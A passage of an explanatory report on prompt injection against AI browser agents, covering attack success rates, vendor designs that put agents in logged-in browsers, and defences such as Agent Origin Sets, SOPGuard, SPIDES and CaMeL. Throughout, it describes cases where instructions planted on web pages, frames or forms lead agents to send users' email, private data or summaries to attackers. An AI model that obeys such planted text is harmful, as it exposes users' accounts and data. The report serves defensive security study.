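| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% (57.1% with safeguards) | VentureBeat |
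| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 1 and 15 | 0.5% and 5.5% | Schneier |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 1 and 15 | 0.2% and 2.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% | Schneier |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 1 (average) | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Nvidia Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, Gray Swan tracker | 15 | 94.3% | iAfrica |

The rows come from different tests, so only those from the same source and test are directly comparable. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding environment, but most attackers succeeded when it operated a graphical interface, so a single number for a model can be misleading.

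### Whether better models will solve it

Models are harder to fool than they were in 2025, and the figures partly support the optimistic view that they keep improving. On Gray Swan's benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts was less than half as likely to succeed against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77% for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rate for its successor, Astra, is about one eighteenth of that. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios.

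A score of zero, however, shows only that the attacks in that test failed. In 2026 Anthropic retired its original browser evaluation because none of its attacks worked on the newest models, and replaced it with one that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. On the new test, Opus 4.5 was vulnerable to 17.6% of the attacks that reached it, and the strongest safeguards available in November 2025 reduced this only to 16.7%. On the old test, that month's safeguards had cut the rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic changed the model's reasoning settings and its grading method in between. Still, the safeguards evidently failed to catch most of the new attacks that would have worked without them. OpenAI has also dropped two of its injection tests because recent models scored at or near the maximum on them.

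Opus 5 did much better on the harder test, with an attack success rate of 3.8% without safeguards. No attack succeeded against it with Anthropic's probes, which scan tool results for injections, and a classifier that checks each action before it runs. Fable 5, another Claude model, had a rate of 0.3% with the same protections, and Anthropic says all those successes were in low-severity scenarios. These good results probably reflect better models as well as better safeguards, but they also depend on how strong attacks were in 2026, much as the 1.4% depended on how strong they were in late 2025.

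Results also depend on who is attacking. Anthropic claims on a help page that attacks on Opus 4.8 in the browser succeed less than 0.08% of the time in an internal test that combines known techniques. VentureBeat reports that in coding, an adaptive attacker built by Gray Swan succeeded against the same model on 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards. The older Opus 4.6 had withstood 200 attempts in coding. Either the newer model was weaker against such attacks or the attacks had become stronger, and the scores don't show which. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, says attackers are getting more sophisticated and now use long passages resembling code that models mistake for genuine instructions.

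Even the best of these rates would leave many people exposed to a large attack. If an attacker sent one email to a million people whose agents read their mail, and 0.21% of the agents followed it, as Astra did in OpenAI's tests, about 2,100 people would be affected. The real number could be much lower, because OpenAI's attacks come from a trained model that is probably better at this than most criminals, and TechRepublic cautions that such percentages do not measure the probability of a breach in practice. It could also be higher, if someone finds a kind of attack that the training didn't cover. A limit on recipients, enforced in code, would stop all 2,100 agents from emailing anything to the attacker.

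## Browser agents: from remote machines to the user's logged-in browser

The harm a browser agent can do after a prompt injection depends mostly on which websites its browser is logged in to. A website recognises a returning visitor by a cookie, which is data that the browser stores at login and sends back with later requests. Whoever controls a browser that holds a bank's cookie can use the account without knowing the password. The earliest browser agents worked in fresh browsers without such cookies. During 2025 several vendors put their agents into browsers where the user was already logged in. In 2026 OpenAI and Google moved some of the work back to remote machines but kept their local agents.

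| Date | Agent | Browser it works in |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic's computer-use demo | A fresh browser in a container on the developer's machine |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator (part of ChatGPT agent from July) | A remote browser |
| 2025 | Google's Project Mariner | Browsers on virtual machines |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome (pilot) | The user's Chrome |
| September 2025 | Gemini in Chrome | The user's Chrome |
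| By October 2025 | Perplexity's Comet | Comet itself, with the user's logins |
| October 2025 | ChatGPT Atlas | Atlas itself, with the user's logins |
| December 2025 | Brave's AI browsing | A separate profile on the user's computer |
| By May 2026 | Codex Chrome extension | The user's Chrome |
| July 2026 | ChatGPT's cloud browser | A remote browser |
| November 2026 | Gemini, as Google then described it | A cloud virtual machine by default |

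### Agents with a browser of their own

In October 2024 Anthropic released computer use, a feature that lets developers have Claude operate a desktop. Anthropic did not supply the desktop. *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability* (Willison, 2024) explains that the developer's software sends Claude screenshots, Claude replies with commands such as a click at a certain point, and the software carries them out. Anthropic's demo ran in a container with its own Linux desktop and its own copy of Firefox.

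Anthropic warned that Claude would sometimes obey text on a web page over the user's instructions, and suggested keeping it away from sensitive data and actions. Willison soon added that Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, had used a web page to get Claude to download and launch a program. In the demo, such a program would run inside the container, away from the developer's documents and logins, but the container also held the developer's access key for Anthropic's service.

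Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)* recommended but did not require a dedicated virtual machine or container, no account logins, a list of permitted domains and human confirmation of some decisions. In 2026 Anthropic's *Computer use tool* still advised developers to use a separate machine and withhold login details. By then the company also offered customers an extension that works in their own logged-in Chrome.

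According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator used a remote browser that OpenAI supplied and the user could take over at any point. OpenAI trained Operator to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and Operator did not collect or screenshot what the user typed during a takeover. The browser started without access to the user's accounts, but once the user had logged in to a site, Operator could carry on in that session. A button in the privacy settings logged the user out of every site at once.

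Operator also declined banking transactions, but it did so because OpenAI had trained it to. An injected instruction that overcame this training could have led Operator to make transactions in a logged-in bank account.

Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* describes a similar setup, with browsers on virtual machines that handled several tasks at once. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* explains that users could teach Google's agent a task by recording themselves in their own Chrome, but the agent then ran the task on Google's machines.

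### Why vendors moved into the user's browser

When OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025, it described the browser as the place where a user's work, tools and context come together, and said the agent was faster and more useful there because it could work with that context (*Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Atlas also offered to import the user's saved passwords and browsing history. The agent could use sites where the user was already signed in and continue a task the user had begun in a tab (*Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*).

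Other vendors made the same move. Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) notes that Comet was already available when Atlas came out. Microsoft added a Copilot Mode to Edge. Flowhat's *What is Codex Chrome* (2026) describes Claude for Chrome as an agent in the browser's side panel that reads pages, clicks and works across tabs. Gemini reached Chrome on US desktops in September 2025, according to Android Central's *Google just gave Chrome a security overhaul for the AI age*.

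The context that makes a local agent useful includes every account the user is logged in to. Brave's researchers warned that if a user is signed in to a bank or email account, asking such a browser to summarise a Reddit post could let an attacker steal money or private data. Willison (2025) reports their demonstration on Fellou, another agentic browser. When a user told Fellou to visit a page the researchers had prepared, the agent opened the user's Gmail, read the subject of the latest email and sent it to the researchers' site. If the user had not been logged in to Gmail in that browser, the agent would have reached a login page instead.

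A local agent also gives attackers a new piece of privileged software to target. ITPro's *Flaw in Chrome’s Gemini Live gave attackers access to user cameras* reports that Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found a fault in Chrome's Gemini panel. Because the panel is part of the browser, it has powers that ordinary web pages lack. A malicious browser extension with only basic permissions could take over the panel, without having to manipulate the model, and through it reach the camera, microphone and local files. Google fixed the fault in early January 2026, about three months after Unit 42 reported it.

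At launch, the agent in Atlas could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach the file system or other applications. According to the help text that Willison quoted on launch day, it also could not access saved passwords or autofill data. OpenAI does not explain how it enforced these limits, but the obvious way would be to remove the relevant functions. The limits would have protected the user's Mac well but not the user's logged-in accounts, because an agent that can click and type in a mailbox can act there without a password or a file.

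### Atlas's logged-out mode

To protect the user's accounts, OpenAI offered a logged-out mode. According to its help page, the agent in this mode "won't use any pre-existing cookies" and won't be logged in to any of the user's online accounts without specific approval. An injected instruction to open the user's mailbox would therefore normally lead to a login page. But if the user lets the agent log in to a site, it can use that account for the task and is exposed to any instructions that strangers have left there.

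Users had to choose this mode. In November 2025 OpenAI advised selecting it when the agent is only doing research, such as for a holiday, and needs no account. The advice is sound, but following it requires users to predict at the start whether a task will need a login, and many probably never looked for the setting.

Logged-out mode also excluded much of what OpenAI advertised. The launch announcement suggested that the agent could order the ingredients for a dinner party, or read a team's past documents and write a brief. Both tasks would normally need an account. OpenAI evidently thought that making the safer mode the default would mean losing the tasks that justified building a browser.

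Prompt injection can still cause some harm when the agent is logged out. In one of OpenAI's examples, an agent researching apartments reads a listing with hidden instructions to recommend it whatever the user's criteria. This attack doesn't require the user's cookies. Logged-out mode also doesn't protect private details that the user types into the request, which an injected agent could still enter into a form on an attacker's site.

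### Brave's separate profile

In December 2025 Brave began testing an agent in Nightly, its testing build, as Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported. The agent must work in a separate profile, which the browser creates when the user enables it. This profile has its own cookies, logins, caches and other site data on the same computer, so the agent cannot use the logins in the user's main profile. Brave says that many of its users are logged in to banks and email, and that keeping the data apart limits the harm if every other defence fails. It describes its safeguards as the minimum it considers necessary even for early tests.

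Brave also blocks four kinds of page:

- the browser's internal pages, such as its settings
- pages without encryption (those that don't use HTTPS)
- Chrome's extension store
- sites that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as dangerous

Blocking the settings and the extension store presumably stops a prompt-injected agent from weakening the browser. But none of the four categories covers sensitive sites, so the list doesn't prevent a user from logging in to a bank inside the agent's profile. According to Brave's help page, the profile and its data remain after the user closes the window, so a login made for one task may still be there for the next. The same page advises users to avoid sensitive tasks.

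In Brave's design, one model both reads pages and acts on them. A second model checks the proposed actions against the user's request without receiving the raw page. But it reads the first model's output, and Brave acknowledges that a malicious page could shape that output to mislead the second model.

In May 2026 Brave extended the feature from Nightly to all its release channels, though users still had to turn it on through an experimental setting. Brave calls agentic browsing "inherently dangerous" and says it wants feedback from testers before a wider release. It is unclear how much of this caution comes from Brave's general doubts and how much from the inconvenience of the separate profile.

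### The return to remote machines

OpenAI discontinued Atlas less than a year after launching it. Hall reported the decision in *OpenAI is discontinuing ChatGPT Atlas, its standalone desktop browser* on the day the company released a new ChatGPT desktop app. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* said Atlas would stop working on 9 August 2026. It said the aim was a more capable browser experience in ChatGPT and did not mention prompt injection.

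Users of Atlas could move to either of two local browsers. The first is built into the ChatGPT desktop app and keeps its cookies separate from the user's Chrome, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It starts without the user's Chrome logins, but the user can sign in to sites there. Unlike Atlas, it lets the agent start downloads. The second is the user's own Chrome, which the agent controls through an extension. OpenAI recommends the extension for tasks that need an existing login.

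According to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*, Chrome may ask the user to let the extension read and change data on all websites, and read the browsing history from every device signed in to the account. OpenAI's agent applies narrower rules. By default it asks before using each new site, and it asks every time it wants the history. Users can turn off the site prompts but not the history prompts. OpenAI treats browsing history as a particular risk because a malicious page could lead the agent to copy it elsewhere.

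OpenAI's remote browser came back in a more restricted form than Operator. In July 2026 it could not log in to websites or complete payments, and it stopped the task if a site required either, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. This was close to a compulsory logged-out mode on a separate machine. In August OpenAI added logins, and MacStories tested them the day after, as described in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*.

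By late November, OpenAI had updated that help page to describe the login process. ChatGPT pauses at the login page, and a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The user then types the username and password into a form that sends them straight to the remote browser, so the agent's model never receives them. ChatGPT doesn't store the password, but the browser keeps the session for future tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

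Google reached a similar arrangement. It shut down Mariner on 4 May 2026 and moved the technology into Gemini's developer interface and Gemini Agent, according to Digital Trends' *Google pulls the plug on Project Mariner* (2026). Around the same time, Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* listed research on sites the user signs in to among the agent's uses. In November Google wrote that, by default, Gemini browses and runs code in microVMs, small virtual machines in Google's cloud. At a login page, Gemini stops and hands the live browser to the user, who logs in and hands it back. On the web and on Android in the US, Google's password manager can fill in the login on sites the user approves, without showing the password to the model.

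These handoffs keep the password from the agent, so a prompt injection cannot make the agent reveal it to an attacker, who might try it on the user's other accounts. The remote machine also protects the user's files, open tabs and everyday logins. But once the user has logged in, the agent can use that account much as the user can. It could read the account's records, submit forms and perhaps change settings, unless the website asks for the password again or another check stops it.

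Saved logins weaken the separation over time. A remote browser that starts with no accounts may be logged in to a dozen after a few months of use, and an attack during any later task could reach every account that is still logged in. Both vendors let users clear the saved logins. A browser that discarded them after every task would be safer, but the user would have to log in each time, often with a code from a phone.

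Remote browsers also fail at some tasks that local ones can do. OpenAI acknowledges that some sites block its cloud browser but work normally in the user's own. MacStories could not get the feature to work through Safari on a Mac. The feature worked better on an iPhone, although one site required several CAPTCHAs. After one of the iPhone logins, the agent collected and analyzed the data the reviewer wanted.

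That may partly explain why no vendor has relied on remote machines alone. Anthropic has kept its agent in the user's Chrome, and Google has done the same with Gemini. In August 2026, Google extended Auto Browse, which carries out tasks in the browser, to US subscribers on Android, according to Kylon's *Gemini in Chrome reaches Android users in the US with Auto Browse*.

### Checking a utility bill in four settings

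In an example from Google's November post, a user wants to know why their electricity bill came to $389. Suppose the user also asks whether another plan would be cheaper, and the agent reads a price-comparison site where an attacker has planted instructions. The user's everyday browser is logged in to the electricity company, an email account, a bank and an employer's internal site. For simplicity, assume that the attack succeeds, nobody is watching, and the agent has no connections to other apps and no limits on which sites it may visit.

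| Setting | Can the agent do the task? | What the injected agent could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Remote, logged out | Only the price comparison, using figures the user supplies | Whatever the user typed, and public web pages |
| Remote, logged in to the electricity company | Yes | The bills, home address, usage records and plan settings, plus any accounts still logged in from earlier tasks |
| Local, logged out | Only the price comparison, using figures the user supplies | Whatever the user typed, public web pages, and any pages on the home or office network that need no login |
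| Local, logged in | Yes | The electricity account, email, bank and employer's site, and anything else with a live login, plus the local network |

The table includes the local network because a browser on a laptop can load pages that are unreachable from outside that network, such as a printer's settings page.

In both logged-out settings, the agent cannot find the cause of the high bill because the hourly usage records are behind a login. In Google's example, Gemini matches those records against the pricing periods and finds that the cause is a heat pump that starts at about 4 p.m., when electricity is most expensive. The records are sensitive because hourly electricity use can reveal when a house is empty.

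The two logged-in settings do the task equally well if the electricity company's site accepts a remote browser. But the local agent can also reach the user's bank and mailbox, which the task doesn't involve. An attacker taking over the mailbox would probably do the most harm, since many sites send password-reset links by email and the attacker may be able to use them to take over other accounts. Logging in again on a remote machine takes perhaps a minute and keeps the agent out of the bank and mailbox.

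That advantage shrinks if the user has connected other services. In Google's version of the task, Gemini also looks through past billing emails, so it can reach the mailbox whatever machine its browser runs on. ChatGPT may also use a connected app instead of the cloud browser. If the user's mailbox is connected, a prompt-injected agent could search it without logging in through the browser.

A separate set of cookies protects a user's accounts more than a separate machine does. If the user has logged in only to the electricity company in Brave's agent profile, an agent hijacked by prompt injection could reach about the same accounts as one in a fresh remote browser with the same login, even though the profile is on the user's laptop. The remote machine adds protection if the attacker breaks out of the browser.

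Users who want an agent in their everyday browser get neither kind of separation. Chrome instead tries to narrow the access described in the last row of the table by limiting Gemini to sites related to the task, through a mechanism called Agent Origin Sets. In this example, the limit would have to allow the electricity company and the comparison site and block the bank.

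## Which sites a browser agent can read: origin limits and tests of seven browsers

Chrome's limit on Gemini adapts the same-origin policy, a browser rule that dates from 1995, according to the University of Washington's news office. The policy stops code on one website from reading the content of another, so a user can keep a bank's site and an untrustworthy site open side by side.

### Why the same-origin policy does not stop an agent

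An origin has three parts: the scheme (http or https), the host name and the port number. Two pages share an origin only if all three match (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*). The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a page have different origins, as do versions of a site with and without "www". When a script on one page tries to read data from another, the browser compares their origins and blocks access if they differ. The rule also covers frames, which display one site inside another, so the many advertisements that appear in frames cannot read the page around them.

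The same-origin policy restricts scripts but not people. A user can read an account number on one site and type it into another, and the browser does not interfere because the user chose to move it. An agent moves data in much the same way. It reads the first page, keeps the text in its context, and later types some of it into a second page. The browser does not block this because no script has read data across origins.

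If the second page contains a prompt injection, the attacker can use the agent to fetch data that a script on that page could not obtain. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that in such a browser the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Parker describes the full design of Google's limit, which works roughly as follows:

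1. The planning model, which reads web pages, proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A gating function decides which of them are relevant to the user's task. It does not receive web content, so text on a page cannot influence it directly.
3. Chrome keeps two sets of approved origins for the session. The agent may read content from read-only origins. On read-writable origins it may also click and type.
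4. Chrome withholds content from other origins. The user still sees an advertisement in a frame, but the model does not.
5. If the agent wants to visit a new origin, a variant of the User Alignment Critic, a separate model that checks proposed actions, judges whether the origin is relevant before Chrome loads it. The same check applies when a page redirects the browser by itself.
6. If the model writes a web address, ordinary code allows it only if it is a known, public address, because an address can carry private data.

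The user can also share a page with Gemini directly, but the planning model still needs the gating function's approval to add an origin.

In the electricity bill example, instructions planted on the price-comparison site could not make the agent open the bank's or the employer's site unless the gating function wrongly allowed it. The comparison site is harder to classify. If it only displays prices, it can be read-only, which prevents the agent from typing the user's records into it. If it requires annual consumption, the agent needs to type there, and a planted instruction could direct the agent to enter the home address as well. Origin Sets would permit that, because both sites belong to the task.

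Ordinary code can keep the agent to the approved list of sites, but a model decides at least some of what goes on that list. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Google decides which sites are relevant, or how well that decision withstands malicious input.

Google's first release tracked only the read-writable set. Parker explains that the right balance is hard to find before seeing how users' tasks interact with the restrictions, and that Google would tune the system to reduce unnecessary friction. A single set can't distinguish between reading a page and typing into it, which is the distinction that matters for the comparison site. Parker doesn't say whether the first release limited what the agent could read outside that set.

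### A stricter rule from Trail of Bits

In January 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, which recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents. The firm had attacked several agentic browsers and obtained data from sites where the user was logged in. It did not name the products because their vendors declined to coordinate disclosure.

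Under its proposed rule, the browser records the origin of every page and attachment that enters a chat, and the number of origins determines what the agent may do next:

- With no origins in the chat, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
- With several, it may send none, because nobody can tell which origin influenced the model's output.

A web search counts as several origins, so the agent may search only at the start of a chat. Code can enforce this rule exactly, with no judgement about relevance. But the electricity task would be impossible in one chat, because the agent could not open the comparison site after reading the bill. The approach seems to rule out most of the tasks for which people would want an agent that works across sites, though Trail of Bits calls it flexible.

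The rule also leaves a gap within a single site. In one of the firm's attacks, a malicious direct message on Instagram led the agent to collect the user's contact names or message snippets. If the agent had a tool for using the page, one possible way to send this data out was Instagram's own chat. The rule would allow this because everything would happen on one origin.

As a short-term measure, the firm suggests running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies, much as in Atlas's logged-out mode. It acknowledges that this would be similarly inconvenient.

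### The University of Washington tests

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products. They used the latest stable versions on a Mac and tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its agent mode. They left out Safari because it could only summarise pages.

They asked what an agent could read, including frames, other tabs, hidden text and pages personalised for a logged-in user. They also asked whether it could read what the user had typed, and whether it would type, click or run code itself. Finally, they asked whether information from one site stayed in the chat and appeared while the user was on another.

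The researchers built pages on two domains, each with a different fact about a fictional Alice. One page, for example, stated that she liked cats and contained a frame stating that she liked horses. If the agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read the frame. They recorded a "yes" after one success and a "no" only after at least three failures in fresh chats.

| Agent | Read a frame from another site | Read a tab from another site | Typed into a page when the user asked |
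|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Atlas, ordinary chat | No | Only through chat memory | After permission to switch to agent mode |
| Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, with Auto Browse |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |

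None of the products applied the same-origin policy to frames. Each either read frames from both the same site and other sites, or read neither. Comet came closest to the policy with tabs, since it read other tabs from the same site but not tabs from other sites. The column on tabs probably understates what the more capable agents can reach, because an agent that can open pages does not need the user to have them open.

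The table covers Brave Leo, the assistant in Brave's stable browser. The Brave agent with a separate profile was still available only in Brave's testing build, so these results don't apply to it.

For Firefox, a "no" on frames clearly means that the agent cannot read them. When the user clicks a button to summarise the page, Firefox writes a prompt that the user can read, and it contains the outer page's text but not the frame's content. For ordinary Atlas the cause is less certain, because early trials sometimes included text from frames and later ones did not. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model's training, rather than the browser, was responsible.

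In the tests, Atlas in agent mode and Claude for Chrome both read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run its own code inside a page, even in a frame from another site. It is a browser extension with permission to access every site, whereas the other agents are part of the browser.

### The attack on Atlas, and the vendors' replies

The researchers demonstrated a complete theft of data across origins only on Atlas in agent mode. The test page contained an injected instruction and a frame from a different site. When the user asked for a summary, the agent included the frame's content and entered the summary into the attacker's page, which sent it to the attacker's server. The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame stealing from the page around it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this version more worrying because a malicious advertisement could use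 it. The first version is less practical on real sites, since sensitive pages usually block other sites from embedding them or do not show the user's private data when embedded.

Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions for the attack because they could read content from another origin and enter text into a page. They refused the researchers' basic injected instructions, and the researchers did not try to develop better ones. The study therefore shows that the browser would not have stopped the theft if an injection had worked, but it did not measure how often one would work.

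The tests didn't examine Origin Sets, and the first release did not include the full design, so the result for Chrome does not show that the mechanism failed. Google also introduced Auto Browse during the study. The frame concerned the same fictional person as the user's question, so even the full design might have classified it as relevant.

Some products have another weakness that does not require prompt injection. They combine information from earlier chats, so a false statement on one site can appear in a later answer about another site. Late in the tests, Comet listed animals from several of the pages when the researchers asked about Alice. An attacker could use this to plant a false telephone number for the user's bank.

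Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave all the vendors more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, and Anthropic and Firefox did not reply. The paper lists Perplexity as not having replied, but the University of Washington's later account says it declined the report. OpenAI's reason implies that it does not regard missing isolation between sites as a vulnerability by itself. The researchers consider the missing isolation their main finding, because they expect some injections to succeed.

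### How often agents carry data between sites

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, published in June 2026, measured how often injections lead to such leaks. Its benchmark, SOPBench, has ten categories of page with private data, such as banking and email, and five categories of page where that data could leak, such as Reddit and Google Forms. Most of the pages are synthetic. In each run, the user asks the agent to do a task with private data on one page, then a harmless task on a second page that contains an injected instruction. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the private data the attacker wanted into the second page.

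Wang and colleagues tested five systems, including Comet and Atlas. They had to operate these two by hand, so they did only three runs for each of the 50 combinations of categories. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet leaked it in 92 of 150 when using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three runs are too few to compare individual combinations, but the totals show that leaks were common in this setting.

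These results make the refusals in the University of Washington tests less reassuring. Comet refused a plain instruction on a page in early 2026, but it often followed the SOPBench instructions, which Wang and colleagues wrote to look like natural page content. The two studies used different tasks and versions, so they do not show that Comet became easier to fool.

Wang and colleagues could run more tests on BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. With GPT-5.4 and hand-written attacks, its violation rate ranged from 3% to 100%. The rate was lowest when the data came from a staff recruitment site and the attack was on Reddit, and it was 100% for most attacks through Google Forms. An attacker who owns a form can write all its questions, so a request for private data may look like part of the task. Automatically refined attacks raised the lowest rate from 3% to 49%.

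Without any attack, BrowserOS copied private data in every run when the private page appeared in a frame on the second page and the user asked it to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box. Wang and colleagues observed no violations when the agent visited the two pages one after the other, so the 100% rate is specific to frames. The agent arguably did as the user asked, since the frame was part of the page, but users may not realise that part of what they see belongs to another site.

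### Does SOPGuard weaken the trade-off?

Firefox AI Mode was both the least risky and the most limited product Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested. They think designs like Firefox's severely limit an agent's usefulness, while agents that act like a human user undermine decades of work on browser security. In their paper, they recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Their FAQ, updated in April 2026, is milder and advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome. Microsoft, whose Edge was among the more restricted products, supported the research with gifts.

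The study did not measure how useful the agents were, so the trade-off rests on a plausible reading of the capabilities in the table. The four agents that read frames from other sites were also the ones that could type into pages. Edge, however, read tabs from other sites without asking but could not act on any page. No product that could act on pages also strictly limited carrying data between sites.

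Wang and colleagues tried to build that combination by adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS. SOPGuard is a simple form of information-flow control in which labels record only the data's origin. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard compares the text's labels with the page's origin. If any label differs, SOPGuard stops the agent and asks the user for approval.

SOPGuard reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero, both with and without attacks. Success on ordinary tasks barely changed. On Mind2Web, a collection of web tasks, BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 scored 0.328 without SOPGuard and 0.324 with it, and none of the differences on the four benchmarks was statistically significant. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Wang and colleagues also tested five detectors of injected content, and none had both few missed attacks and few false alarms. One, WebSentinel, missed almost no attacks but flagged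 6% to 44% of clean pages, depending on the site.

SOPGuard relies on the agent's model to decide which earlier data a new piece of text came from, so it is not entirely deterministic. Applying every earlier label to the new text would be safer but would trigger many unnecessary prompts. The average overlap between GPT-5.4's list of origins and the correct list was at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. Wang and colleagues also designed attacks to make the model assign the wrong labels. These attacks raised the violation rate only slightly, but they acknowledge that stronger ones may exist.

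These results weaken the trade-off, because SOPGuard stopped the leaks in the benchmark and still let BrowserOS act on websites. But they do not show that isolation has no drawbacks. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a paper partly by Microsoft researchers that proposes a rival system, points out that a ban on moving data between sites can seem harmless when the benchmark has no legitimate tasks that involve such movement. In the paper's own benchmark, MicroNet, 22 of the 56 ordinary tasks require moving data between sites.

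On MicroNet, SOPGuard again completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent, and it needed only 0.22 approvals per completed task on average. But the test assumed a user who approves every legitimate request and can recognise the unsafe ones. Real users are less reliable, and each approval interrupts them.

SOPGuard did much worse on security in this test, with between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeding, depending on the model. Zverev and colleagues let the attacker choose the model's output in most cases where the model had read untrusted content. The figures therefore show how much protection remains once an attacker controls the model's output, not how often attacks would work in practice. Many of the attacks stayed within one site, for instance by posting private account information in a public comment there. Others triggered an unwanted action without moving data between sites.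 SOPGuard was not designed to stop either kind.

SPIDES blocked all the attacks and completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the ordinary tasks. It blocks attacks by hiding untrusted and confidential parts of a page from the main model until the model requests them, then restricting what the agent may do next. But it averaged 1.84 approvals per completed task, against SOPGuard's 0.22, and cost roughly twice as much to run as an unprotected agent. It also depends on website operators to label the trustworthy and private parts of their pages. MicroNet has these labels because Zverev and colleagues built the sites themselves.

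In the electricity example, SOPGuard would ask the user for approval before the agent typed their consumption into the comparison site. The user wants the comparison and would probably approve. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the request shows the two sites involved, and it would show the same two if a planted instruction had led the agent to add the user's home address to the text.

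## Google's layered defences for Gemini compared with CaMeL

SOPGuard relies on a model to identify which site a piece of text came from. CaMeL, a research system that Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in spring 2025, uses ordinary code for this. Google was adding defences to its assistant, Gemini, at the time, and credits CaMeL with partly inspiring one of them. But in Google's products, the model that decides what to do still reads text written by strangers, which CaMeL prevents.

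### How CaMeL carries out a request

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It keeps the two models of the dual-LLM pattern, but the planning model writes a complete program at the start instead of choosing one step at a time. Willison illustrates this with a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

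1. The planning model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it in a variable whose contents the planning model never sees.
3. The interpreter gives the email to a second model, which has no tools and must return something in the form of an email address.
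4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email, and that the email came from outside.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. In Willison's example, the program may always fetch mail, but it may send mail only to a trusted recipient. If the recipient is unknown, the system can ask the user.

CaMeL calls the records in step 4 capabilities. They are tags on each value that show where it came from and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each policy is a Python function that examines a tool call and its arguments, then allows or refuses the call and gives a reason.

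A hidden instruction in the email could make the second model return the attacker's address. It could not add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before anything opened the email. The false address would carry the email's tag, so the policy would apply to it. In the plain dual-LLM pattern, the message would have gone to the attacker.

The drawback is that the planning model must write code for data it has not seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which adapts CaMeL to groups of agents, notes that the tool descriptions in AgentDojo, a common benchmark for prompt injection, don't specify the format of each tool's results. An ordinary agent can call the tool and look at the result, but CaMeL's planner can't, so developers have to add the formats to the descriptions beforehand.

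The separation can also protect the user's privacy. If the second model runs on the user's own computer, the company that hosts the planning model never receives their email.

### What CaMeL costs, and what it does not stop

AgentDojo tests agents on 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases in simulated banking, travel, Slack and office applications. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2025 preprint of the CaMeL paper for the result that, with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and an undefended agent completed 84%. No attack of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded, and CaMeL used a little under three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

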